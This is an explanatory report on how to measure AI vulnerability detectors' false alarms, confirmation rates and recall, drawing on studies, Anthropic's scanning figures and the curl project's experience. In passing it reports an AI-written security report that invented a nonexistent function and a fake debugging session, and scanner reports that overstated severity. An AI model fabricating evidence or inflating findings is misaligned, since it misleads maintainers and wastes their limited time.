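The 1% and 0.1% prevalences are assumptions, since nobody can count undiscovered flaws, but the pattern holds for any low prevalence. Catching every flaw would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 15%. Claude Opus 5 had a precision of 70% in AWS's direct test. At a prevalence of 1%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2%, though AWS chose its samples to be hard.

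Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches a computer's logs for break-ins. "Base rate" is another name for prevalence, and the fallacy is to ignore it. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagines a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from attacks. Even if a detector caught every attack record and raised false alarms on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it raised false alarms on one in 1,000 harmless records, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

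Axelsson also drew on studies of people who monitor power stations and mills, which suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. If code reviewers react the same way, low precision wastes their time and leads them to dismiss real flaws.

### Eleven tools on live code

In a project-scale study, Li and colleagues measured how often tools' findings are wrong when flaws are as common as they are in real software. They tested five specialised AI tools, two general agents (Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) and four traditional analysers. They first ran the tools on 265 known flaws, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java, covering eight types of weakness. They then ran them on recent versions of 24 open source projects or modules, including parts of the Linux kernel, Vim and Jenkins, looking for one type of flaw in each. They checked up to 300 warnings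 per tool and project, 6,442 in all, and judged 5,896 false.

The table gives the specialised tools' results with GPT-5.4. The number of known flaws varies because most tools handle only some of the types.

| Tool | Kind | Known flaws found | False discovery rate, live C and C++ | False discovery rate, live Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | General agent | 165 of 265 (62%) | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code | General agent | 192 of 265 (72%) | 74% | 82% |
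| INFERROI | Specialised AI | 33 of 50 (66%) | – | 96% |
| IRIS | Specialised AI | 33 of 105 (31%) | – | 79% |
| LLMDFA | Specialised AI | 1 of 39 (3%) | – | 100% |
| RepoAudit | Specialised AI | 2 of 110 (2%) | 95% | – |
| KNighter | Specialised AI | 0 of 110 | 96% | – |
| SpotBugs | Traditional | 23 of 155 (15%) | – | 86% |
| CodeQL | Traditional | 37 of 265 (14%) | 86% | 77% |
| Semgrep | Traditional | 7 of 215 (3%) | 100% | 93% |
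| Clang Static Analyzer | Traditional | 0 of 110 | 86% | – |

The overall false discovery rate of 92% gives the most weight to the tools that issued the most warnings. IRIS running on GPT-4, a much older model, produced 1,870 of the false warnings, nearly a third of the total. When IRIS ran on GPT-5.4, its false discovery rate fell from 98% to 79%, but it also found fewer of the known flaws (33 instead of 43).

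On the live projects, Codex reported 44 flaws, 9 of them wrongly, and Claude Code reported 131, 103 of them wrongly. Codex therefore made 35 correct reports, while Claude Code made 28 from three times as many reports. Codex used its tools 32 times per reported warning and Claude Code 21 times, which Li and colleagues suggest is because Codex investigated each warning more thoroughly. But Codex used its tools only about half as often in total, so its ratio was higher because it reported far fewer warnings.

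Codex's result shows that a detector can be precise even where flaws are rare. It raised only nine false alarms across 24 projects with about 25 million lines of code, partly because it left most of that code unread. It read at most 6 million tokens on any project, and the largest project has 6 million lines. Its short list of findings is therefore little evidence about the code it didn't read.

Codex did most of the labelling, including for its own findings. The researchers reviewed 621 of the labels by hand and agreed with 94%. They sampled up to five "right" and five "false" labels for each tool in each repository, which should have covered most of Codex's own 44 findings. A large bias in its favour is therefore unlikely. But with only 44 findings, its overall false discovery rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

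### Where the false alarms came from

Two researchers reviewed 355 warnings by hand and listed the causes. Codex then sorted all 5,896 false warnings by main cause.

| Main cause | False warnings |
|---|---|
| Mistaking harmless code for a source, sink or other danger point | 3,734 (63%) |
| Not following the data far enough through other functions | 861 (15%) |
| Overlooking a check or clean-up step | 543 (9%) |
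| Following a path that the program's structure rules out | 401 (7%) |
| Ignoring conditions that make a path impossible | 247 (4%) |
| Misreading types, language features or the instructions | 110 (2%) |

The researchers agreed with 88% of the 425 classifications they checked, so the smaller counts are rough.

IRIS made the most common mistake when it treated Java's `Map.put()`, which only stores a value in memory, as a dangerous operation. Claude Code made the second when it reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel. The function it flagged returns without releasing some memory, but its caller releases that memory whenever the function fails. In Vim, a model followed a path through two versions of a function, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system, that never occur in the same build.

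False alarms also come in clusters. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings on gpac, a multimedia project, and 4,827 of them had the same cause. The project's conventions guarantee that certain functions never return a null pointer, so its developers don't check for one, and CodeQL flagged every missing check. An engineer who knows the convention could dismiss all 4,827 warnings with one new rule, so counting each as a separate false alarm overstates the work they cause.

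### Dense test code and real applications

*RealVuln* shows what happens to precision when flaws are common. Its 26 repositories are small Python applications with deliberate flaws, intended for teaching or hacking contests. They contain 676 vulnerabilities in about 20,000 lines, or one every 30 lines. These are the results for eight of its 15 scanners:

| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
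| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 93% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 49% |
| SonarQube | 61% | 7% |
| GitHub Security Lab's agent | 61% | 8% |
| Kolega.Dev | 39% | 81% |
| Snyk | 28% | 17% |
| Semgrep | 21% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 79% here, but 21% when it ran inside Claude Code on Li and colleagues' live projects. The languages, flaw types and prompts also differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to flaw density, although density alone would be enough to cause one this large. Sonnet's scores work out to about 340 correct findings and 90 false ones. If flaws were a hundred times rarer and false alarms just as frequent, it would make 3 or 4 correct findings and the same 90 false ones. The real drop should be smaller, because teaching applications probably also contain more safe code that looks suspicious than live projects do.

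*RealVuln* gives first place to Kolega.Dev, which its own makers sell. Its score weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, and with equal weights Kolega.Dev drops to sixth. *RealVuln* discloses the conflict of interest and publishes its data. A different ranking rule also changes how GitHub's agent looks. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes the agent as very effective at finding high-impact flaws, yet it found only 8% of the flaws in *RealVuln*. The agent selects only three to five kinds of threat to check per repository, so it can give useful advice and still miss most of the flaws.

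Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports a test on 11 large Python web applications, all actively maintained. Semgrep's researchers reviewed all 445 findings by hand and confirmed most of their verdicts by running the application. Claude Code, then using Sonnet 4, was right in 46 of 330 findings, or 14%. Codex, using o4-mini, was right in 21 of 115, or 18%. (Semgrep calls these "true positive rates", a term that normally means recall, but they are precision.)

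Those models are now more than a year old, and the Codex results in Li and colleagues' study suggest how much agents have improved since. The prompt also encouraged false alarms by telling each agent that people had already reported several vulnerabilities of the type in question. Semgrep also sells a rival scanner. The test is still useful for showing how much precision can vary. When Claude Code looked for missing access checks, which let one user open another's data, 22% of its findings were correct, compared with 5% for SQL injection. Even for access checks, it was right in all 10 findings on one application and none of 7 on another. An average from other people's code is therefore a weak guide to the precision a buyer will get.

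### Using a model to filter the warnings

Language models can also remove false alarms that other tools raise. The Chinese technology company Tencent runs its own scanner on every code change, and developers check the warnings. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 of those warnings, 328 false and 105 real. The warnings concerned three common types of bug (null pointers, out-of-bounds reads or writes, and division by zero), not all of which are security flaws.

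A model given a basic prompt removed only 26% to 52% of the false alarms. The best method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to find the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the reported bug. A model then examines the code to judge whether those conditions can all hold at once.

| Model used with LLM4PFA | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 75% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 79% |
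| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 88% |

This is strong evidence that many false alarms don't necessarily rule out a tool. But the filter kept at most 88% of the real bugs with any model, and Du and colleagues note that companies expect to keep at least 90%.

If a filter with Claude Opus 4's rates checked the 1,080 findings from the 10,000 changes, it would cut the 990 false alarms to about 59 and keep 79 of the 90 real flaws. Precision would rise from 8% to 57%. The detector had already missed 10 of the 100 flaws, and the filter would discard another 11, so the combined miss rate would be 21%.

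An agent that filters out false alarms can also dismiss real flaws, and it is much more likely to dismiss some kinds than others. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, had agents review scanner warnings on the OWASP Benchmark's small Java programs. Together, four scanners had flagged 98% of the safe programs, and the best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, reduced that to 6%. When run on 1,411 vulnerable programs, the same agent dismissed 314 of them, or 22%. It dismissed about 1% of the SQL injection flaws but 77% of the weak encryption and 84.5% of the weak hashing. An agent can trace an injection flaw from the user's input to the database, but a weak algorithm leaves no such path, and the agent often dismissed it as poor practice or assumed a protection that wasn't there. A team could let this agent filter injection warnings and have people review the cryptographic ones.

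Xiong and Zhang also tested agents on 50 warnings from real Java projects. Their headline result is that OpenHands with GPT-5 identified 93% of the false alarms. Their table shows that, in the 48 cases it completed, the agent removed 28 of 30 false alarms but also dismissed 12 of the 18 real problems. With DeepSeek Chat, the same agent dismissed none of the real problems but removed only 39% of the false alarms.

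A further test used 50 warnings on C and C++ code whose flaws developers had fixed 10 to 12 months after the model's training cutoff. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 removed 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed only 1 of 28 correct warnings. Some warnings concerned only unused variables, which are easier to judge than most security flaws. The model alone, with a single prompt, removed 8 of the 22 false alarms, and it did no better when the researchers gave it every file that the agent had opened. This indicates that the agent's step-by-step investigation helped.

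A filter's benchmark score can also fall sharply on real code. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models as filters for CodeQL warnings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.91 on the OWASP Benchmark but 0.37 on warnings from real projects. GPT-5 did best on the real projects, where it kept 91% of the true flaws.

Filtering is already ordinary practice. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026), for example, shows developers how to have agents review findings from the scanners Semgrep and Bandit. Anyone who builds such a filter must also decide what happens when the model times out or returns garbled output. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter that, in those cases, keeps every finding in the affected batch so that a technical failure can't hide a flaw.

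### Measuring false alarms on one's own code

Public tests of filters can also mislabel warnings. *SastBench* (2026) takes its real flaws from CVE records and treats other scanner warnings as false alarms, an assumption it describes as mostly but not always correct. An organisation can avoid relying on such labels by checking a sample of findings from its own code.

1. **Run the detector on consecutive changes.** The last 2,000 changes will do, as long as nobody selects them. Use the same prompt and tools as in real use, and don't tell the detector that flaws are present.
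2. **Group the findings that share a cause.** Report the number of groups as well as the number of findings.
3. **Check 100 findings drawn at random.** Decide beforehand whether sensible advice about safe code counts as right. Semgrep's researchers counted it as wrong. With 100 findings, the margin of error on precision is at most 10 points either way.
4. **Work out the false positive rate.** Suppose the detector flags 200 of the 2,000 changes, once each, and 90% of the checked findings are wrong. It then wrongly flagged about 180 changes, or 9%. Strictly, the divisor should be the number of safe changes, but nearly all changes are safe, so the total is close enough.
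5. **Break the results down by type of flaw.** Sample more findings of any type that the organisation particularly cares about.
6. **Check what the filter discards, if there is one.** In the example with 10,000 changes, only about 1 discarded finding in 90 is a real flaw, so a random sample of 100 would contain none about a third of the time. It is more informative to run the filter on warnings about known flaws of each type.

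Measuring false alarms mostly takes people's time. Tencent's developers spend about 10 minutes on each warning, and a second reviewer spends another 10 on each one the first considers false. Xiong and Zhang took about 20 hours to label their 50 Java warnings, or 24 minutes each. Li and colleagues spent more than 150 hours on 355 warnings, about 25 minutes each, though that included working out the causes. At those rates, checking 100 findings takes one person between 17 and 42 hours.

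Du and colleagues report that a model's written explanation cuts a 10-minute check to about 3 minutes, even when parts of the explanation are wrong. But a reviewer who spends three minutes reading a persuasive explanation may accept a false alarm. Many of Claude Code's findings about missing access checks looked correct to Semgrep's researchers at first, and they had to test the application to discover that the findings were wrong.

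The models are usually cheap to run. On the live projects, Codex cost an average of $5.38 per project and Claude Code $9.67, or about $3.70 and $8.30 per correct finding. If each check takes 25 minutes, reviewers would spend about half an hour per correct finding from Codex and nearly two hours per correct finding from Claude Code. Some specialised tools cost far more. LLMDFA with GPT-5.4 averaged $58 and 25 hours per project, and all ten of its findings were wrong.

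The checking time per real flaw is the time per finding divided by the precision. At 20 minutes per finding, the 10,000 changes would require:

| Share of changes vulnerable | Filter | Findings to check | Real flaws among them | Hours of checking | Hours per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | 1,080 | 90 | 360 | 4 |
| 1% | Yes | 139 | 79 | 46 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | No | 1,008 | 9 | 336 | 37 |
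| 0.1% | Yes | 68 | 8 | 23 | 3 |

At Tencent's highest price of $0.12 per warning, filtering the 1,080 findings would cost about $130. The filter would save 314 hours of checking but discard 11 real flaws. That may be worthwhile for a team that uses the detector as an adviser and would never have had time to check every finding. If the detector is a gate, those 11 flaws enter the product along with the 10 the detector missed.

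## Confirm the findings by reproducing them

The best way to confirm a particular finding is to trigger the flaw it describes. Checking a sample of findings gives only the share that are wrong, and someone who has to repair the code needs to know whether the finding in front of them is right.

### From candidate to confirmed flaw

To confirm a finding, a tester first needs an input that should trigger the flaw. For the vulnerable version of `answer`, the simplified Heartbleed function, this is a four-byte message with a stated length of 65,535 bytes. The tester sends it to a copy of the program built with a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which should report the illegal read, and then to the repaired version, which should reject it. If both versions crash, either the repair is incomplete or the crash has another cause.

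A crash proves that the mistake exists, but not that an attacker could gain anything from it. To show that an attacker could, the tester writes an exploit (a working attack) and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no damage. A convincing exploit for Heartbleed would recover a secret that the tester had placed in the server's memory.

People then have to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw in practice, and how serious it is. An AI can write a test program that crashes an internal function by passing it arguments no real caller would pass. The crash is real but harmless. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool and library that runs in billions of devices, describes a similar problem in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. AI models find strange combinations of curl's options that do misbehave, but that no application is likely to use.

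These judgements are hard even for people who know the code well. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, reports that the curl team takes from hours to several days to assess a reported flaw, usually with several of its seven members involved. They agree on a severity with the person who reported it, and they draft a first patch partly to make sure they have understood the problem. They also change their minds. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, recalls confirming a seventh vulnerability for the coming release and then deciding that it was just a bug.

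Whoever confirms a finding should run the test personally, because a report's description of a crash may be false. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examines an older AI-written report that named a function that didn't exist and included an invented debugging session for a crash that never happened. Such inventions are now rare. Current AI reports to curl often include a working reproducer, a small program or input that triggers the problem, and Stenberg notes that producing one used to be a hard part of a reporter's work. If a vendor's detector can't supply reproducers for memory errors, the vendor should now have a good explanation.

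### Flaws that don't crash

A memory checker can't confirm a broken access rule, because the program runs normally but gives data to someone who shouldn't have it. Anthropic's models found one such flaw in Gitea, a system for hosting code, where a key issued for one repository could extract data from others. To confirm this, a tester can create two repositories and try to read the second with the first one's key. But the tester has to know that a key should work for only one repository. If nobody wrote that rule down, only the software's owners can say whether the behaviour is a flaw.

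Other flaws in a program's logic are easy to demonstrate. In wolfSSL, an encryption library, Anthropic's Mythos model built an exploit that forged the certificates websites use to prove their identity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have used it to host a fake bank site that looked legitimate. A forged certificate that the library accepts is as clear a result as a crash. It can also reveal a far more serious flaw. Anthropic's list of published flaws rates this one critical, while an out-of-bounds read in the same library, which a memory checker catches easily, is rated low.

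That list had 95 CVE records on November 2, 2026. By its bug classes, 65 of them (68%) are reads or writes outside a block of memory, or uses of memory the program had already released. Only two are labelled broken authorization. The mix partly reflects the software Anthropic scanned, much of it in C, and the list includes only public flaws. But curl is also written in C, and Stenberg counts only 14 of its 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 (17%) as mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. A memory checker would probably not have flagged most of the other 67.

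A programme that relies on crashes to confirm findings will therefore confirm many memory errors but few flaws of other kinds. Anyone relying on its record should ask for the confirmed findings by type, because even hundreds of confirmed overflows give little reason to trust the detector's findings about access rules.

### What Anthropic's 94.2% counts

The largest public record of confirmed AI findings comes from Anthropic's scans of open source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, which on November 2 covered the findings of the previous year:

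| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| All reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic engaged six firms to review candidate vulnerabilities. The firms try to reproduce each candidate, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. They confirmed all but 367 of the candidates they reviewed.

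Of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers, 63% went out without the outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. These aren't among the table's 6,009 confirmed findings, so the 94.2% doesn't apply to them. Anthropic notes that they may include false positives, though it calls all 5,087 "vulnerabilities" in its summary. About 4,100 of the confirmed findings don't appear among the reviewed reports. Some are duplicates, and others are waiting because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

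The 94.2% also includes some findings that are of little use. A finding counts as a true positive if somebody had already reported the same bug, or if the bug is real but the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, perhaps because the code isn't normally reachable. Anthropic counts these because the firms decide before the maintainers have seen the report. This is a sensible way to measure whether the models invent flaws, but not how many findings make software safer. Anthropic calls the rate only one proxy for impact, says the firms may make mistakes in either direction, and considers the number of patches more reliable.

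A patch is stronger evidence because it shows that a maintainer thought the problem was worth fixing. But the share of reports that have been patched, 12%, is a poor estimate of the share that were right, because patches take time and Anthropic may overlook fixes that maintainers release without an advisory.

The 6,376 reviewed findings, 17% of the candidates, are also not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to those that look critical or severe. If they had been drawn at random, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. Nobody can say how many of the other 31,590 are real, or even whether the proportion is higher or lower than among the reviewed findings. More reviews chosen in the same way won't answer that, but reviewing 400 of the remaining candidates at random would estimate the proportion to within about 5 percentage points at worst.

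Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains why the totals for all reports, direct reports and acknowledgements were lower in November than in October. Anthropic had discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings, and it stopped counting them, along with some that it had withdrawn. Each duplicate may have been a correct finding, but maintainers had received more than one report about the same bug.

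### How severe the confirmed flaws were

Reproducing a flaw doesn't confirm the severity that a model gave it. In May, Anthropic published results for 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical and that the firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had then assessed:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and still high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
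| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

90.6% of the findings were real, but more than a third did not deserve their severity rating. If a team relied on the model's ratings to decide which flaws to repair first, 38 of every 100 items at the top of its list would belong lower down or not on the list at all.

Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 candidates rated high or critical, and estimated that Mythos had already found nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity. The estimate assumes that the 4,450 candidates not yet assessed resemble those that have been.

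In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity, who works for the vulnerability data seller VulnCheck, objects that Anthropic publishes these ratings without the underlying measurements. Security teams normally calculate severity with CVSS, a scoring system with separate entries for factors such as whether an attacker needs a login. Without those entries, an outsider can't tell why Claude rated flaws too high, or whether Claude, the firms and the maintainers used the same scale. The objection still holds, since Anthropic's glossary in November defined severity only as the assessor's rating of impact.

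Garrity also found several flaws whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's report, which would make those findings correct but no longer needed. The maintainers may have fixed the flaws independently, or another researcher may have found them first, as the security company Aisle did with a flaw in OpenSSL that it helped to fix.

Some of Garrity's other complaints concerned Anthropic's ledger of findings, which was only three weeks old at the time. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash of the details and later reveals the details themselves, so anyone can check that they haven't changed. In June the ledger showed only 27 fixed flaws and left out a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had already publicised. By November it had 7,349 entries, and the FreeBSD flaw was on the dashboard. The hashes are a good safeguard against rewriting a finding afterwards, but they don't show that the finding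 was right.

The backlog has got worse. Garrity calculated that at the pace of the first 60 days, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidates. There were then about 21,400 candidates that no maintainer had received, and by November there were about 32,900. (The removal of duplicates from the reported total accounts for some of the increase.)

### Reports with and without a human check

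GitHub and Microsoft took the opposite approach in their pilot of MDASH, Microsoft's detection system, which reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 reports. InfoQ (2026) describes separate agents that scan the code, debate the findings, validate them, remove duplicates and try to exploit what remains. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH as a pipeline that emits "validated, proven findings".

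People still checked the findings in the pilot. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, GitHub's security team removed duplicates after the first scan. Seven Microsoft researchers then verified the remaining findings by hand and worked out repairs, which took about two days per project. By November 15, the six projects had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and released 14 of the fixes.

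That is a much higher share than Anthropic's 12%, but the comparison isn't fair to Anthropic because the pilot covered six well-known projects that a GitHub fund supports, and each report included a proposed repair. We also can't calculate the original scan's precision from the 99 reports. They are at most a few per cent of the "thousands" of findings, but many of the discarded findings may have been duplicates, or real flaws that the researchers considered too minor to report.

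Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends findings straight from the model to projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company does this because its human reviewers can't keep up with its models. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws.

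The curl project joined, and on November 5 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, with reproducers. The scanner had rated one of them medium and 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Just a bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not even a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

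The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

So 41 of the scanner's 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg concludes that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Reproducers didn't prevent this, because a reproducer shows what the program does, not whether that behavior matters for security.

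This batch suggests that Anthropic's 94.2% may count real bugs rather than real vulnerabilities. Anthropic's description of the review switches between the two terms, and the figure is much closer to curl's 91% for bugs than to its 11% for vulnerabilities. The gap between the two rates is probably smaller for most software, because experts and AI tools have searched curl unusually hard, its team had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, and nearly all of these findings were minor even by the scanner's own rating. Anyone offered a confirmation rate should still ask who confirmed the findings and what they counted as confirmed. Confirmation from the people who maintain the code is the most useful.

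Mozilla's Firefox results come closer to that standard. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's developers decided these flaws needed fixing, so the count is good evidence that the flaws were real. It is weak evidence about false alarms, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of findings Mozilla rejected. The comparison between the two models is also uncontrolled, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

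Organisations that scan their own code can also act faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than open source patching mainly because the customers were fixing their own code, while open source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a coordinated disclosure process.

### The load on maintainers

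Those volunteers do most of the work of confirming findings. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools. An AI scan of an application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

At first, many of the vulnerability reports that AI users sent to the curl project were invented. To remove the incentive, the project stopped paying for reports at the start of February 2026. It also left HackerOne, the service it used to receive them. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) says that curl returned to HackerOne a month later because GitHub and email had worked less well, but didn't bring back the payments.

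Invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and better ones have replaced them. In September 2025, curl was getting three or four security reports a week. By May 2026 it was getting more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever. Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones because nobody can dismiss them at a glance, and each is now hundreds of lines long. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

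Other work suffers as a result. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, apologises to contributors because security reports had left too little time to review their changes. A week later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, mentions that a security engineer at Trail of Bits had spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. The curl team treated one of the issues as a confirmed vulnerability.

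In July, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency arose, and the maintainers returned to improving the software. They had feared a flood of saved-up reports when they reopened in August, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counts only seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, then paused reports for three weeks. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, reports no emergencies during that pause.

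A pause only delays the work, so curl has asked people since October 26 to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. More people can then help assess them and check the fixes. But attackers also get a little longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, so severe flaws stay private. Stenberg considers this unfortunate but unavoidable. Rejecting all low-severity reports wouldn't work, because someone else could use the CVE programme's appeals process to register a genuine vulnerability that curl had rejected.

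A detector's findings are useful for oversight only if somebody has time to confirm them. An organisation that plans to use a detector should first work out how many findings its people can check in a week. If it produces more than that, unconfirmed findings will pile up, including real flaws. Stenberg's experience also suggests an easy improvement, which is to have a person introduce the AI's full report with a short paragraph explaining the problem.

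### Code without findings

Reproducing a finding shows that the vulnerability is real, but it provides no evidence that the rest of the code is safe, because there is nothing to reproduce where the detector reported nothing.

A detector can report nothing and still miss real vulnerabilities, as happened with curl in August. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security "shows an empty list". Aisle then ran its own system on the code. The next day Stenberg counted 29 reports from Aisle and none from Mythos, and six CVEs followed (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Aisle has a commercial reason to publicise this, but Stenberg's post was public before Aisle's findings were. On October 14, curl shipped a release that fixed another 22 vulnerabilities, one of them so serious that the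 team released it a few weeks early.

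## Estimate what the detector misses

The two AI systems that had nothing more to report on curl had clearly missed flaws, but nobody knows what share they missed. Calculating their recall would require a full list of the flaws in the code, and nobody has one for curl or any other large program in use.

Even the lists of known flaws that researchers compile for tests are incomplete. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), researchers inspected 50 reports from their detector, Creed, and judged 37 correct. The test's list included only 23 of those 37 flaws, and developers have patched 11 of the 14 it lacked. By that count, the list held about 62% of the real flaws in the sample. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research, reports that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, though few records name the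 tool behind a finding. Many of those flaws must have been in the code for years without appearing on any list.

An evaluator can still estimate recall by rerunning the detector on old code with known flaws, by planting flaws, or by comparing independent searches of the same code. Each method is biased, and it helps to know whether it overestimates or underestimates recall.

### Rerunning the detector on old code

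The largest test of this kind comes from the Linux kernel, where an AI system called Sashiko reviews proposed changes before maintainers accept them. When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" tag naming the earlier change that introduced it, so a tester can check whether a reviewer would have caught the bug in that change. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) reports this test on 1,000 recent, unfiltered bugs. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of them, up from the low 30s a couple of months earlier.

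With 1,000 bugs, the 53% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The set includes every kind of bug, so the figure isn't specific to security flaws. Gushchin points out that some bugs, such as build failures and performance problems, are hard or impossible to spot by reading the code.

The 53% also covers only bugs that human reviewers missed, because a bug they caught would never have entered the kernel and needed a fix. Suppose a batch of changes contains 100 bugs and human reviewers catch 80. The 53% applies to the remaining 20, of which Sashiko would catch about 11. Its recall on the other 80 could be higher or lower. For a project that keeps its human reviewers, the 53% is more useful than recall on all bugs, because it estimates what the AI adds. A project that wants to replace them would need a test that includes the bugs they catch.

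The set also contains only bugs that somebody eventually found. Bugs that remain undiscovered are probably harder for Sashiko too, so its recall on all bugs that get past human review is probably below 53%. If any answers leaked into the model's training data, that would also make the 53% figure too high. The false alarm rate is less well measured. The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* documentation puts it well within 20%, based on limited manual checks.

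The origin of the list matters as much as its length. Snyk, which sells code scanners, tested language models against a list of vulnerabilities that its own static analyser had produced. The best configuration caught 81% of them, but that figure measures agreement with Snyk's product. A flaw that both tools missed would not affect the score.

People can build a better list by hand, though it takes a lot of work. For Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, reviewers checked 275 labels in four codebases, all concerning missing access checks. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* reports that a single scan by most models found only about 15% of such flaws. The exception was Semgrep's own product, which is a reason for caution. By contrast, Claude Code found 72% of the 265 known flaws in Li and colleagues' study, which covered other types of weakness. A recall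 figure from a test of memory leaks, for example, is a poor guide to how many missing access checks a detector will find.

Test designers can also make the task too easy by telling the detector where to look. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models 21 C and C++ files, each containing a known flaw. Composer-2.5 found 19 of the flaws when it had a call graph, and GPT-5.5 found 15. In ordinary use, a detector first has to pick the right file out of thousands, so its recall will be lower.

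Testing a detector on real, unpublished flaws avoids the problem of leaked answers. *MobileCybench* (2026) uses 24 flaws in mobile applications, 23 of which its researchers discovered themselves. The agents they tested found 19 of the 24 (79%), but that total combines the results of many configurations, and the list contains only flaws that the researchers were able to find.

### Planting flaws

If a tester plants the flaws, the tester has a complete list of what the detector should find, and the answers can't have been in the detector's training data. For example, deleting the length check from `answer` plants a copy of Heartbleed.

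DARPA, the US defence research agency, did this on a large scale in its AI Cyber Challenge. Competitors built systems to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in major open source projects, including the Linux kernel. Aggarwal and Singh report in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* that the best systems found 37% of the planted flaws in 2024 and 86% a year later. The winning systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. Those 18 can't be used to calculate recall, because nobody knows how many other real flaws the code contained.

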